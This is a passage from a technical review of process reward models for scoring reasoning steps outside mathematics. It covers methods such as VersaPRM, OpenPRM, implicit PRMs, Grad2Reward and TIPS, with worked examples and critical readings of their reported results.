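VersaPRM starts from the Llama model trained on PRM800K, shown in the table above, and is then trained on the new labels. Its largest gain was in law, where accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.9%, or about 11 or 12 more correct answers out of 145. In history the gain was about two questions out of 150. Zeng and colleagues contrast the 7.9-point gain in law with 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in their abstract, but in their results table 1.3 is the gain for *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM and Qwen's is 0.35.

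Comparing VersaPRM with the model it was trained from isolates the effect of the new labels, which added 3.5 points in mathematics, 3.0 in the neighbouring sciences and engineering, and 2.5 in the other nine subjects. Zeng and colleagues write that VersaPRM's advantage over mathematics PRMs grows with distance from mathematics. Its advantage over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM does grow, at 1.7, 2.9 and 2.9 points across the same three groups, but its advantage over the Llama model shrinks.

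A PRM could improve in every subject just by getting used to the format of the chains, since the training and test chains come from the same policy model and the same benchmark. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics chains and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics, so training on varied subjects helps beyond making the format familiar. But both PRMs had already been trained on PRM800K, so more mathematics chains may have added little.

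Other variants suggest that general knowledge matters more than earlier training on mathematics. A version that skipped PRM800K did worse only in mathematics and about as well in other subjects. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse overall, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its limited general knowledge. They also had the 70B model rewrite correct steps to contain errors, but the 73,829 wrong steps this added did not significantly improve results.

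VersaPRM also helped with chains from stronger policy models. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, it gave a slight gain over majority voting. Zeng and colleagues ran this test only on the law questions, with 16 chains each, because of the cost. The result gives little evidence about whether VersaPRM would help with the much stronger reasoning models that now exist.

The table above uses 16 chains per question, while some of the paper's charts go up to 128. Majority voting improves with more votes, so a gain over it at 16 chains is not comparable with a gain at 128. A difference in the number of chains may be why a later paper, *ContextPRM* (2025), reports that VersaPRM gained 2.2 points in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, while Zeng and colleagues report 3.3 for the same subjects.

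Zeng and colleagues compared VersaPRM with majority voting and other PRMs. Lee and colleagues later made the comparison with ORMs in the same subjects.

### Relabelling the same chains

*ContextPRM* uses the same 84,098 chains with new labels from GPT-4o mini. Its definition of a bad step explicitly includes misreading the question and drawing a conclusion that does not follow. The new judge placed the first error earlier in 42.8% of the chains and later in 1.6%, so the two judges agreed about the first error in only 56%. The new judge also found an error in a quarter of the chains where the 70B judge had found none. The counts alone do not show whether the new labels are more accurate or merely stricter.

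The resulting PRM takes only the question, the previous step and the current step as input, so that it has to evaluate the transition between the two steps. In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, it beat majority voting by 6.5 points, but in mathematics it did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. The new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by 0.8 points in those nine subjects, the shorter input alone by 1.1, and the two together by 4.3.

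The paper attributes the gain to learning a logical flow common to all subjects, but one of its own examples casts doubt on this. The question is which vitamin the body needs for the beta-oxidation of fatty acids, and the answer is riboflavin. One step in a chain is the claim that biotin is a crucial cofactor. VersaPRM scored that step 0.98 and ContextPRM scored it 0.01. The error is factual rather than logical, and recognising it takes knowledge of biochemistry. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of false facts.

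PRMs trained on a single subject also helped on other subjects. Training on psychology chains alone gave an average gain of 3.6 points over majority voting, compared with 3.4 for philosophy, 2.9 for health, 1.7 for physics and 1.2 for history. The paper's explanation is that psychology and philosophy depend more on logic, while history and physics depend more on knowledge. That seems doubtful for physics. A simpler explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that a model already trained on mathematics learns less from subjects close to mathematics. Some subjects also had fewer than 500 training questions, which might have limited their PRMs' gains.

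A PRM trained on good labels can still perform poorly. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model on VersaPRM's data. In health, its best-of-N accuracy fell from 60.7% with 16 samples to 57.1% with 32 and 64. In history, it rose only from 48.0% to 48.7%. A larger pool contains more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that the PRM scores highly. The paper's own method, conditional reward modelling, did better in almost all of the five subjects tested.

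### From mathematics to code

Transfer looks much easier between mathematics and programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The PRMs then chose among programs written by three policy models. The table gives their average accuracy over four programming benchmarks.

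| Policy model | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM had the higher score in eight of the twelve individual comparisons, and the code PRM in two. Better data may partly explain the mathematics PRM's lead. Chen and colleagues kept mathematics steps only where several language models agreed on the location of the error, and they drew on existing datasets that included human labels. With the strongest policy model, the advantage over majority voting shrank, and on one benchmark both PRMs did worse than majority voting.

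Chen and colleagues also found that the responses the PRM chose in the two fields were more alike than responses in general, by a measure based on how they activate a language model's weights. In one example, the PRM gave higher scores to passages in which the policy model rechecked its work. Rechecking could help in any subject, but a PRM can reward it without detecting whether the facts are right. Programming has much more in common with mathematics than law does, so this result doesn't contradict the weak transfer that Zeng and colleagues found.

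### A PRM for finance

Another approach is to train on one subject and give the judge better information about it. *Fin-PRM* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese multiple-choice finance questions that come with expert explanations. A language model extracted financial terms and definitions from these explanations so the judge could check facts against them. Medical PRMs that use retrieved text work similarly.

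The training set has just 3,000 chains, all written by DeepSeek-R1. Each step receives three scores between 0 and 1. An importance score gives the share of eight continuations that reach the right answer, a quality score comes from a model judge, and an accuracy score is the average of two yes-or-no judgments, one on the procedure and one on the facts. If the scores are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the combined score is

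$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\, r_k$$

and the step counts as right if $r$ is above 0.5. This formula gives the highest of the three scores the most weight. Take a step with a sound procedure and a false fact, so that its accuracy score is 0.5, and suppose that its importance is 0.25 and its quality 0.70. The plain average is 0.48, which would make the step wrong. The formula gives 0.52, so the step counts as right despite the false fact.

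Each whole chain also gets a label. It is positive if

$$r^{\text{out}} + 1.5\, r^{\text{cover}} > 1.25$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r^{\text{cover}}$ is the share of relevant financial concepts that the chain mentions. A chain with a correct answer can fail if it mentions too few of them. Less sensibly, a chain with a wrong answer passes if it mentions more than five-sixths of them.

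Even so, when the PRM chose among 16 responses to finance questions, it beat majority voting by 5.1 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell below majority voting as the number of responses grew. Zhu and colleagues got their best results by giving the average step score and the whole-chain score about equal weight. Step scores alone did consistently worse, so some of the gain comes from the whole-chain score, which was trained partly on final answers.

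The specialised PRM had a much smaller advantage at choosing training data, and most of the benefit did not require a PRM trained on finance. Fine-tuning a 7B model on 1,000 chains selected by Fin-PRM raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 58.2%. Chains selected by the two mathematics PRMs raised it to 56.5% and 57.1%, while randomly selected chains lowered it to 43.8%.

### Judges that write their own criteria

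All the judges so far use a fixed idea of a good step, which is awkward for open-ended requests because a cover letter and a chemistry explanation need different standards. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* has the judge write the standards as well. GPT-4o compares a better and a worse response to the same request and lists the reasons for the difference as criteria. An automatic filter removes the poor ones, and the method arranges the rest in a tree with broad criteria above narrower ones. For each new step, a model picks the criteria that apply, about 3.7 on average, and scores the step on each.

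The scores can point in different directions, so the method compares steps by Pareto dominance. If $s_l$ is a step's score on criterion $l$, step A dominates step B when

$$s_l^A \ge s_l^B \text{ for every } l, \quad \text{and} \quad s_l^A > s_l^B \text{ for at least one } l$$

Suppose three versions of a paragraph on zoning policy get these scores for accuracy and for dealing with objections: 8 and 6, 7 and 6, and 5 and 9. The first version dominates the second because it is more accurate and deals with objections equally well. The third deals with objections better than the other two but is less accurate, so the method doesn't rank it against them. The policy model trains only on pairs in which one version dominates the other. This avoids having to decide how much accuracy is worth relative to other qualities, but it leaves out the pairs that involve hard trade-offs.

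The criteria seem to carry over between subjects. Criteria built from school science questions worked on chemistry problems, while a conventional judge given worked examples from school science did worse on chemistry than a judge given no examples.

The method also works without reference answers. For two benchmarks of open-ended requests, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the researchers had GPT-4o write the criteria from 5,000 examples of human preferences. A 7B policy model trained with these criteria performed nearly as well as one trained on human step labels. However, GPT-4o also scored the steps and judged the final responses, so the policy model may have learned GPT-4o's biases. Only human graders or an unrelated judge could rule that out.

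### From multiple choice to free-form answers

The results from multiple-choice questions are most relevant to short free-form answers with a reference. VersaPRM's judge uses the reference answer but does not require an exact match, so the same pipeline could label a reasoning chain about grapefruit juice and the enzyme CYP3A4. Best-of-N selection with VersaPRM also beat majority voting, and it does not need sampled answers to match each other.

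This labeling method may not work as well for essays and legal memos, because the judge would have no reference answer to read. A stronger judge might not need one, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

Multiple-choice questions also require less reasoning from the policy model. In a law question, the options usually indicate which rules and outcomes to consider. In a free-form answer, the policy model has to identify the issues itself, and its worst mistake may be to miss one. A PRM that scores only the written steps has no step to mark down when the answer omits a defence or overlooks a deadline. The first-error labels record such an omission only if the judge blames a later step for it.

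Finally, these selection tests check only whether the chosen answer letter is correct, not whether the PRM scored each step correctly. A PRM can raise accuracy by favouring chains that look like a competent student's, even if it often marks the wrong step as the error. Such mistakes hardly matter when choosing an exam answer, but they matter more in a legal memo, where readers rely on the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Zeng and colleagues list harder, open-ended problems as future work. A simple first test would be to remove the options from their law questions, let VersaPRM choose among the free-form answers, and have lawyers grade the results.

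## Deriving step scores from judgements of whole answers

People and reward models can rank two essays without a reference answer. Several methods turn judgements of whole responses into scores for their parts, so nobody has to label individual steps. Researchers have tried most of these methods only on mathematics.

### Preference trees in OpenPRM

Zhang and colleagues built OpenPRM for instructions without a reference answer. The procedure has six stages:

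1. Llama 3 models write 64 responses to the same prompt.
2. Existing ORMs score each response as a whole.
3. A program splits the responses into sentences. It cuts only where a line break follows a full stop, so a "sentence" can be a short paragraph.
4. The program merges near-identical sentences into one node of a tree if they come at the same position and after the same node. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of small changes that turn one text into the other.
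5. Each node gets the mean score of the responses below it.
6. The PRM trains on pairs of partial answers that begin the same way and then continue with a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring sentence.

If $L(P)$ is the set of responses that pass through node $P$, and $R_k$ is the ORM's score for response $k$, the score of the node is

$$V(P) = \frac{1}{|L(P)|}\sum_{k \in L(P)} R_k$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a short argument about taller buildings near a railway station, and there are four responses instead of 64:

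| Response | Opening sentence | Score of the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Taller buildings would let more people live near the trains." | 0.9 |
| 2 | "Taller buildings would let more people live close to the trains." | 0.7 |
| 3 | "Towns have argued about building heights for many years." | 0.2 |
| 4 | "Towns have argued about building heights for many decades." | 0.4 |

The program merges the first two openings into one node and the last two into another. The first node scores (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8 and the second scores (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, so the PRM learns to score the first opening higher. The second sentences of responses 1 and 2 could form another pair, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues drop pairs whose scores are too close. In this example, a minimum gap of 0.3 would leave only the pair of openings.

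If $p_c$ is the preferred partial answer to prompt $x$ and $p_r$ is the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, p_c) - r_\theta(x, p_r)\big)$$

where $r_\theta$ is the PRM's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. ORMs commonly train with the same loss, so partial and whole responses can go into one training set. The trees supplied about 70,000 pairs from UltraFeedback (a varied collection of instructions), 13,000 from school science questions and 20,000 from MATH. HelpSteer 2, a preference dataset, added about 7,000 pairs of whole responses.

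Zhang and colleagues further trained two published ORMs on this data. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two whole responses, so it gives little direct evidence of how well the model scores individual steps. The PRM800K test uses human step labels.

| Test | InternRM | OpenPRM from InternRM | FsfairX | OpenPRM from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 87.6 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
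| RewardBench, difficult chat | 69.5 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 81.1 |
| PRM800K test | 61.0 | 68.1 | 53.3 | 64.3 |

Training InternRM on pairs of whole responses instead gave 88.4 on RewardBench, which suggests that most of the gain came from the partial answers. The paper's appendix, however, gives 89.6 for a version trained on whole-response labels, which would cut the partial answers' contribution from 2.7 points to 1.5. That version scored 63.4 on PRM800K, well below OpenPRM. Some of the improvement on difficult chat may come from HelpSteer 2, because a Llama model trained on that dataset alone scored 76.8 there, while one trained on UltraFeedback's whole-response pairs scored 66.9.

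Merging existing responses takes less compute than sampling continuations and seems to work almost as well. OpenPRM, which merges existing responses, scored 91.9 on RewardBench and 68.1 on PRM800K, while a PRM trained on sampled continuations scored 91.4 and 68.2. Both used the minimum to aggregate step scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate that continuation sampling takes up to ten times as much compute as their method.

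OpenPRM also helped choose among answers outside mathematics. With responses from Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-16 reached 50.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 43.4% for majority voting. The gain was much smaller on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge responses to about 800 open requests. The win rate rose from 34.6% for a single response to 35.8% for best-of-16, but a beam search over sentences reached 39.9%.

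The best sampled answer is usually much better than the one OpenPRM picks. With 128 samples, at least one response was right for nearly every question on most of the benchmarks. Part of this gap comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, which has four options, random guessing would put a right answer among 16 samples 99% of the time, so no reward model could be expected to pick a right answer that often by judging the reasoning. The gap is more informative for open requests, where a response can't succeed by guessing an option.

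### Correctness or the judge's taste

A node's score predicts how highly an ORM will rate responses that continue from it. It works like a soft continuation label, except that the ORM's rating replaces the answer check. In the example above, "Towns have argued about building heights for many years" is true, but it gets 0.3 because the responses that begin with it are weak. The sentence may have made those responses worse, or weak responses may tend to start with it, and the mean doesn't show which.

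Zhang and colleagues print part of a tree that shows how errors in the outcome scores spread. Three responses answer a question about which logical fallacy a debater commits by remarking that an opponent is sweating. All three correctly choose the personal attack, but one has a reward of 0, perhaps because the answer checker misread its last line. That response shares its harmless opening sentence with a response that scored 1, so the opening gets 0.5. A similar opening in the third response gets 1.

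The same example shows how little detail a tree may contain. The responses share at most one sentence before each follows its own branch. Every later sentence has the score of its whole response, so the tree gives no information about which of those sentences is better. Longer and more varied answers would probably split even earlier.

Some evidence suggests that OpenPRM learned more than InternRM's preferences. The correlation between score and response length fell from 0.37 for InternRM to 0.05 for OpenPRM, so OpenPRM favours long answers much less. Its better result on PRM800K also suggests that it learned something about correct steps, although its training data included MATH problems, as PRM800K does. For open instructions, Zhang and colleagues had no human step labels for comparison, so nobody knows how often OpenPRM gives a false sentence a lower score.

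### Copying the outcome to every step

In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately label every step right if the final answer is right, and wrong if the answer is wrong, as happens in the unshared branches of a tree.

Labelling every step with the outcome of the whole answer produces many errors. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged every step in about 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. Copying the outcome would have mislabelled 38% of steps overall. This error rate is similar to that of uncorrected continuation labels on PRM800K, which disagreed with human labels on 34% to 39% of steps.

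FreePRM deals with the noise by adding a third option, "buffer", to right and wrong. For each step the model predicts the three probabilities, which add up to 1. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.4 for buffer, and the step's copied label is "right". If the buffer's probability is added to the label's, the loss is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$, compared with $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ without it. The model can therefore assign probability to the buffer without a large penalty. To stop it from doing this for every step, FreePRM counts the buffer only some of the time, at random. The last step has no buffer and gets a heavier weight, because its correctness is closely tied to that of the answer.

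FreePRM reached an F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench. The same base model scored 28.9 when trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels. In a test with a fifth of the data, the random buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and giving the last step more weight raised it to 49.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra weight on the last step, whose copied label is usually correct. Sun and colleagues tested FreePRM only on mathematics.

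### Implicit PRMs

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, also train on whole-response labels, but they obtain step scores by comparing two language models. One is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\theta$, usually starts as a copy of it and trains as an ORM, with the reward for a response $y$ defined as

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

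where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Training raises this ratio for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each step:

$$r_\theta^t = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier steps. Suppose the reference model gives the step "Haydn died in 1809" a probability of 0.2 and the trained model 0.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, the reward is $0.05 \log 2 \approx 0.035$. If the trained model halves the probability of "Haydn died in 1799", that step gets −0.035. The method is called an implicit PRM because the step scores come from the ORM without separate training. *A Survey of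 Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels.

Yuan and colleagues also prove what the running total of these rewards means. If $q_\theta^t$ is the sum up to step $t$, then

$$q_\theta^t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The result lies between the mean reward of those continuations and the highest one, just as a soft label is a mean and a hard label is a maximum. However, the identity follows from the definition of $r_\theta$ and holds for any two language models, however badly trained. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the ORM's own reward for complete responses, but the ORM could still be wrong about which responses are good.

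Labelling steps in the style of *Math-Shepherd* took 38.8 times as much computation as training an implicit PRM with cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels. Averaged over three policy models and three sample sizes on MATH problems, best-of-N accuracy was 48.4% with the cross-entropy version and 47.8% with Yuan and colleagues' reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. An implicit PRM trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions reached 50.4%, and one trained with another objective reached 45.7%.

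All of these tests were in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues added general instructions from UltraFeedback to the training data, but only to see whether this would improve results on MATH, which it did not. The formula doesn't require a reference answer, since people or an ORM can supply the preferred and rejected responses, but these tests don't show whether the resulting step scores would be useful for essays.

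Even in mathematics, a model can evidently learn to rank whole solutions without learning where they go wrong. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit PRM from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 197,000 labelled solutions. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same model without this training scored 63.8 when prompted to judge the steps.

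The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME applies the idea during reinforcement learning. In each cycle, the policy model writes several responses to each prompt, and a verifier marks the final answers. PRIME keeps only prompts with both right and wrong responses, updates the implicit PRM on those marks, and then trains the policy model on token rewards combined with outcome rewards. Because the PRM keeps learning from new responses, it doesn't need a separate training phase beforehand.

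The model card for *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* reports an average of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 32.2% before this training. This gain combines the effects of the token rewards and ordinary outcome rewards. PRIME's tests cover mathematics and programming, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. Its own method removes this restriction by training the implicit PRM on preferences between whole sequences of an agent's actions.

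### Rubrics and Grad2Reward

A single overall score for an essay or a medical answer does not show which qualities the judge rewarded. Rubric scoring makes the standard explicit by giving a model judge a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. The judge marks whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

Suppose a user on a cholesterol drug asks about grapefruit juice. A rubric might give 5 points for explaining that the juice can raise the level of the drug, 3 for suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist, and −4 for telling the user to stop taking the drug. A response that explains the effect, doesn't suggest a pharmacist and tells the user to stop earns 5 − 4 = 1 point. Dividing by the 8 positive points available gives a score of 0.125.

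Early rubrics contained broad principles, and later ones are specific to a task or even a single question. According to *EvoRS* (2026), recent methods also write or update criteria during training by comparing responses, but they mostly don't change how they combine the scores. *Open Rubric System* (2026) does, by having a judge compare two responses on each criterion and then combining these preferences, instead of adding up points for each response separately.

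Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide a rubric score among the tokens of the response. For each criterion that the judge marks as met, they calculate how strongly each token influenced the verdict. Let $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the judge, and let $z$ be the verdict on criterion $c$. The influence of the token is

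$$b_t = \mathbf{e}_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)$$

The gradient $\nabla$ measures how the probability of the verdict would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. Multiplying it by the embedding estimates how much the probability would change without that token. A softmax then turns these numbers into positive shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the points.

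In the grapefruit example, the explanation is worth 5/8 = 0.625. If the tokens of the explanatory sentence have 80% of the influence, that sentence receives 0.5 and the rest of the response shares 0.125. The −4 points would fall mainly on the advice to stop taking the drug. No token loses points for the response not mentioning a pharmacist, because Grad2Reward distributes points only for criteria that the response meets.

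A step can also influence the verdict without being correct. A false but confident explanation could convince the judge that the response meets the criterion, and the explanation would then receive most of the reward.

Grad2Reward was tested mainly outside mathematics, unlike most methods that need no step labels. The researchers trained three small policy models on two medical and two scientific question sets. During training, a frozen copy of the policy model served as the judge, and a larger model graded the final answers against rubrics. The table gives the scores for the smallest policy model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

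| Training reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| One rubric score for the whole response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL (also uses the rubric to guide what the model tries) | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Shares based only on the size of the gradient (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

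Grad2Reward beat the whole-response reward in all twelve comparisons across three policy models, by an average of 2.8 points. It beat RuscaRL in ten of the twelve, and its average lead over all twelve was 1.3 points. Simpler ways of dividing the reward among tokens did worse than the whole-response reward on two of the four tests, so giving each token its own reward does not always help. This is hard to see in the paper's comparison of attribution methods, because the row for the whole-response reward repeats the untrained model's scores.

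The improvement in factual accuracy is less certain. The training reward and the final test both used rubrics, and no people graded the answers. On the hardest GPQA questions, a policy model trained on the science rubrics scored 26.1% and one trained with the whole-response reward scored 24.7%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A judge can also link rubric items to steps directly. Xie and colleagues ask the judge to name the step that each item refers to, and only that step's tokens receive the reward or penalty. They tested this on mathematics and programming. *FaithMed* (2026), which covers medical reasoning with retrieved evidence, uses a judge that scores each step only on the parts of the rubric that apply to it. Training then compares the step with others taken in a similar situation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey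 of rubrics, describes a general move from scoring responses to scoring steps and then tokens.

### Step labels as a by-product

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, returns to right-or-wrong outcomes but has the reward model write a chain of thought about each solution, label each step, and then predict whether the answer is right. The model earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. The idea is that a model that checks the steps carefully will judge the answer correctly more often, so training will reinforce careful checking.

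Fan and colleagues express this as a lower bound. Let $Z$ be the model's chain of thought, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model can tell from the solution before it starts to reason. If $P_e$ is the error rate of its outcome predictions, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the amount of information the chain of thought contains about the step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the error rate, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if all the step labels were known. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit) and the model is wrong 11% of the time (0.5 bits). In mathematics, correct steps almost determine the answer, so the last term might be 0.1 bits, and the chain of thought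 must contain at least 0.4 bits about the steps. For an essay, knowing whether each sentence is correct may leave its overall quality very uncertain. If the last term were 0.6 bits, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee that the chain of thought contains any information about the steps.

The results in mathematics are strong. The table compares TIPS with other uses of the same 4-billion-parameter models. The last column shows each method's average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions. Majority voting among the eight scored 67.8%.

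| Model | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a judge | 0 | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Implicit PRM from the same model | 197,000 | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| TIPS from the same model | 3,200 | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a judge | 0 | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| TIPS from the same model | 3,200 | 85.2 | 73.3% |

For the thinking model, TIPS improved error detection by 25 points but answer selection by only half a point. The chain of thought is essential. When Fan and colleagues had the instruct model output labels without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The method failed on an older Qwen2.5 model, whose step labels got worse even as its outcome predictions kept improving, apparently because it had learned a shortcut.

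Fan and colleagues also tested TIPS on agents that search and use tools. Average accuracy at finding the first wrong turn rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the 4-billion-parameter thinking model. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, it rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it fell from 56.8% to 53.6%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it gathered too little evidence, even if no single turn was clearly wrong.

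### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* presents a method that needs neither step labels nor outcomes. It inserts a plus sign after each step that is supposedly correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and then reads off how probable a language model finds these signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

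$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps about Mozart and Haydn. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability is 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error, so the method picks step 2, which contains the false date.

The researchers score several solutions together because earlier marked solutions serve as examples for later ones. This also led the model to rate the same error position in every solution as very plausible, which they had to correct for. A PRM built from the same language model is then trained to predict error positions with high joint scores, after which it judges each solution separately.

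With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the average F1 on ProcessBench was about 37 when the model scored each solution alone and about 48 for the trained PRM. When choosing among eight solutions, the PRM averaged 60.1% across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical PRM trained on human step labels. Its advantage over majority voting was smaller with larger policy models.

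The researchers tested the method only on mathematics, but it could run on legal or medical chains without changing the data. However, its scores depend on what the language model has already learned. A model that had learned the wrong year for Haydn's death would assign a high probability to a plus sign after "Haydn died in 1799", and the PRM would learn the same mistake. Scoring several chains together wouldn't help if they all gave that year.

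## Rewarding steps that make a known answer more probable

Many free-form questions have a reference answer but no easy way to compare it with the policy model's answer. One group of methods avoids the comparison by replacing the model's answer with the reference answer and measuring the probability the model assigns to it, given the reasoning the model has just written. Good reasoning should raise this probability. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) is an early example, and several versions for general subjects appeared in 2025.

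### The probability of the answer as a reward

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses the probability directly. For a question $x$, a chain of thought $z$ and a reference answer $y^*$, the reward is

$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If $y^*$ is the only correct answer, this equals the average reward from an exact-match checker:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

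A checker scores one sampled answer as 0 or 1, so its reward depends partly on which answer was sampled. VeriFree removes this noise by using the probability of the reference answer as the reward. This probability doesn't equal the checker's average reward when several wordings are correct, because VeriFree counts only the reference wording. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VeriFree reached 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.9% for training with Ma and colleagues' verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were level.

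The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can make it tiny. VeriFree's training data therefore contains only answers shorter than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the mean of the token probabilities instead, and subtract the mean $r'$ that the model gives the same answer without any reasoning:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, z, y^*_{<j}), \qquad \hat{r} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; r - r')\big)$$

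Take the question about grapefruit juice, and shorten the reference answer to three tokens (the probabilities are invented):

| Reasoning before the answer | "inhibits" | "gut" | "CYP3A4" | Product (VeriFree) | Mean | RLPR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.30 | – |
| About enzymes in the gut | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.336 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| About the kidneys | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0 |

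Both rewards are higher for the chain about enzymes, but the product is much more sensitive to single words. In Yu and colleagues' example, raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they trained with the product instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for Ma and colleagues' model and 49.4% for VeriFree.

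A mean has its own problem when the reference runs to hundreds of tokens. Most of those tokens are equally probable whatever the reasoning was, and they drown out the few that depend on it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO), estimate that typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens in their datasets depend on the reasoning. Their method samples several chains for a question, measures the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each reference token's probability across the chains, and gives variable tokens more weight:

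$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}}\; \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, z_i, y^*_{<j})$$

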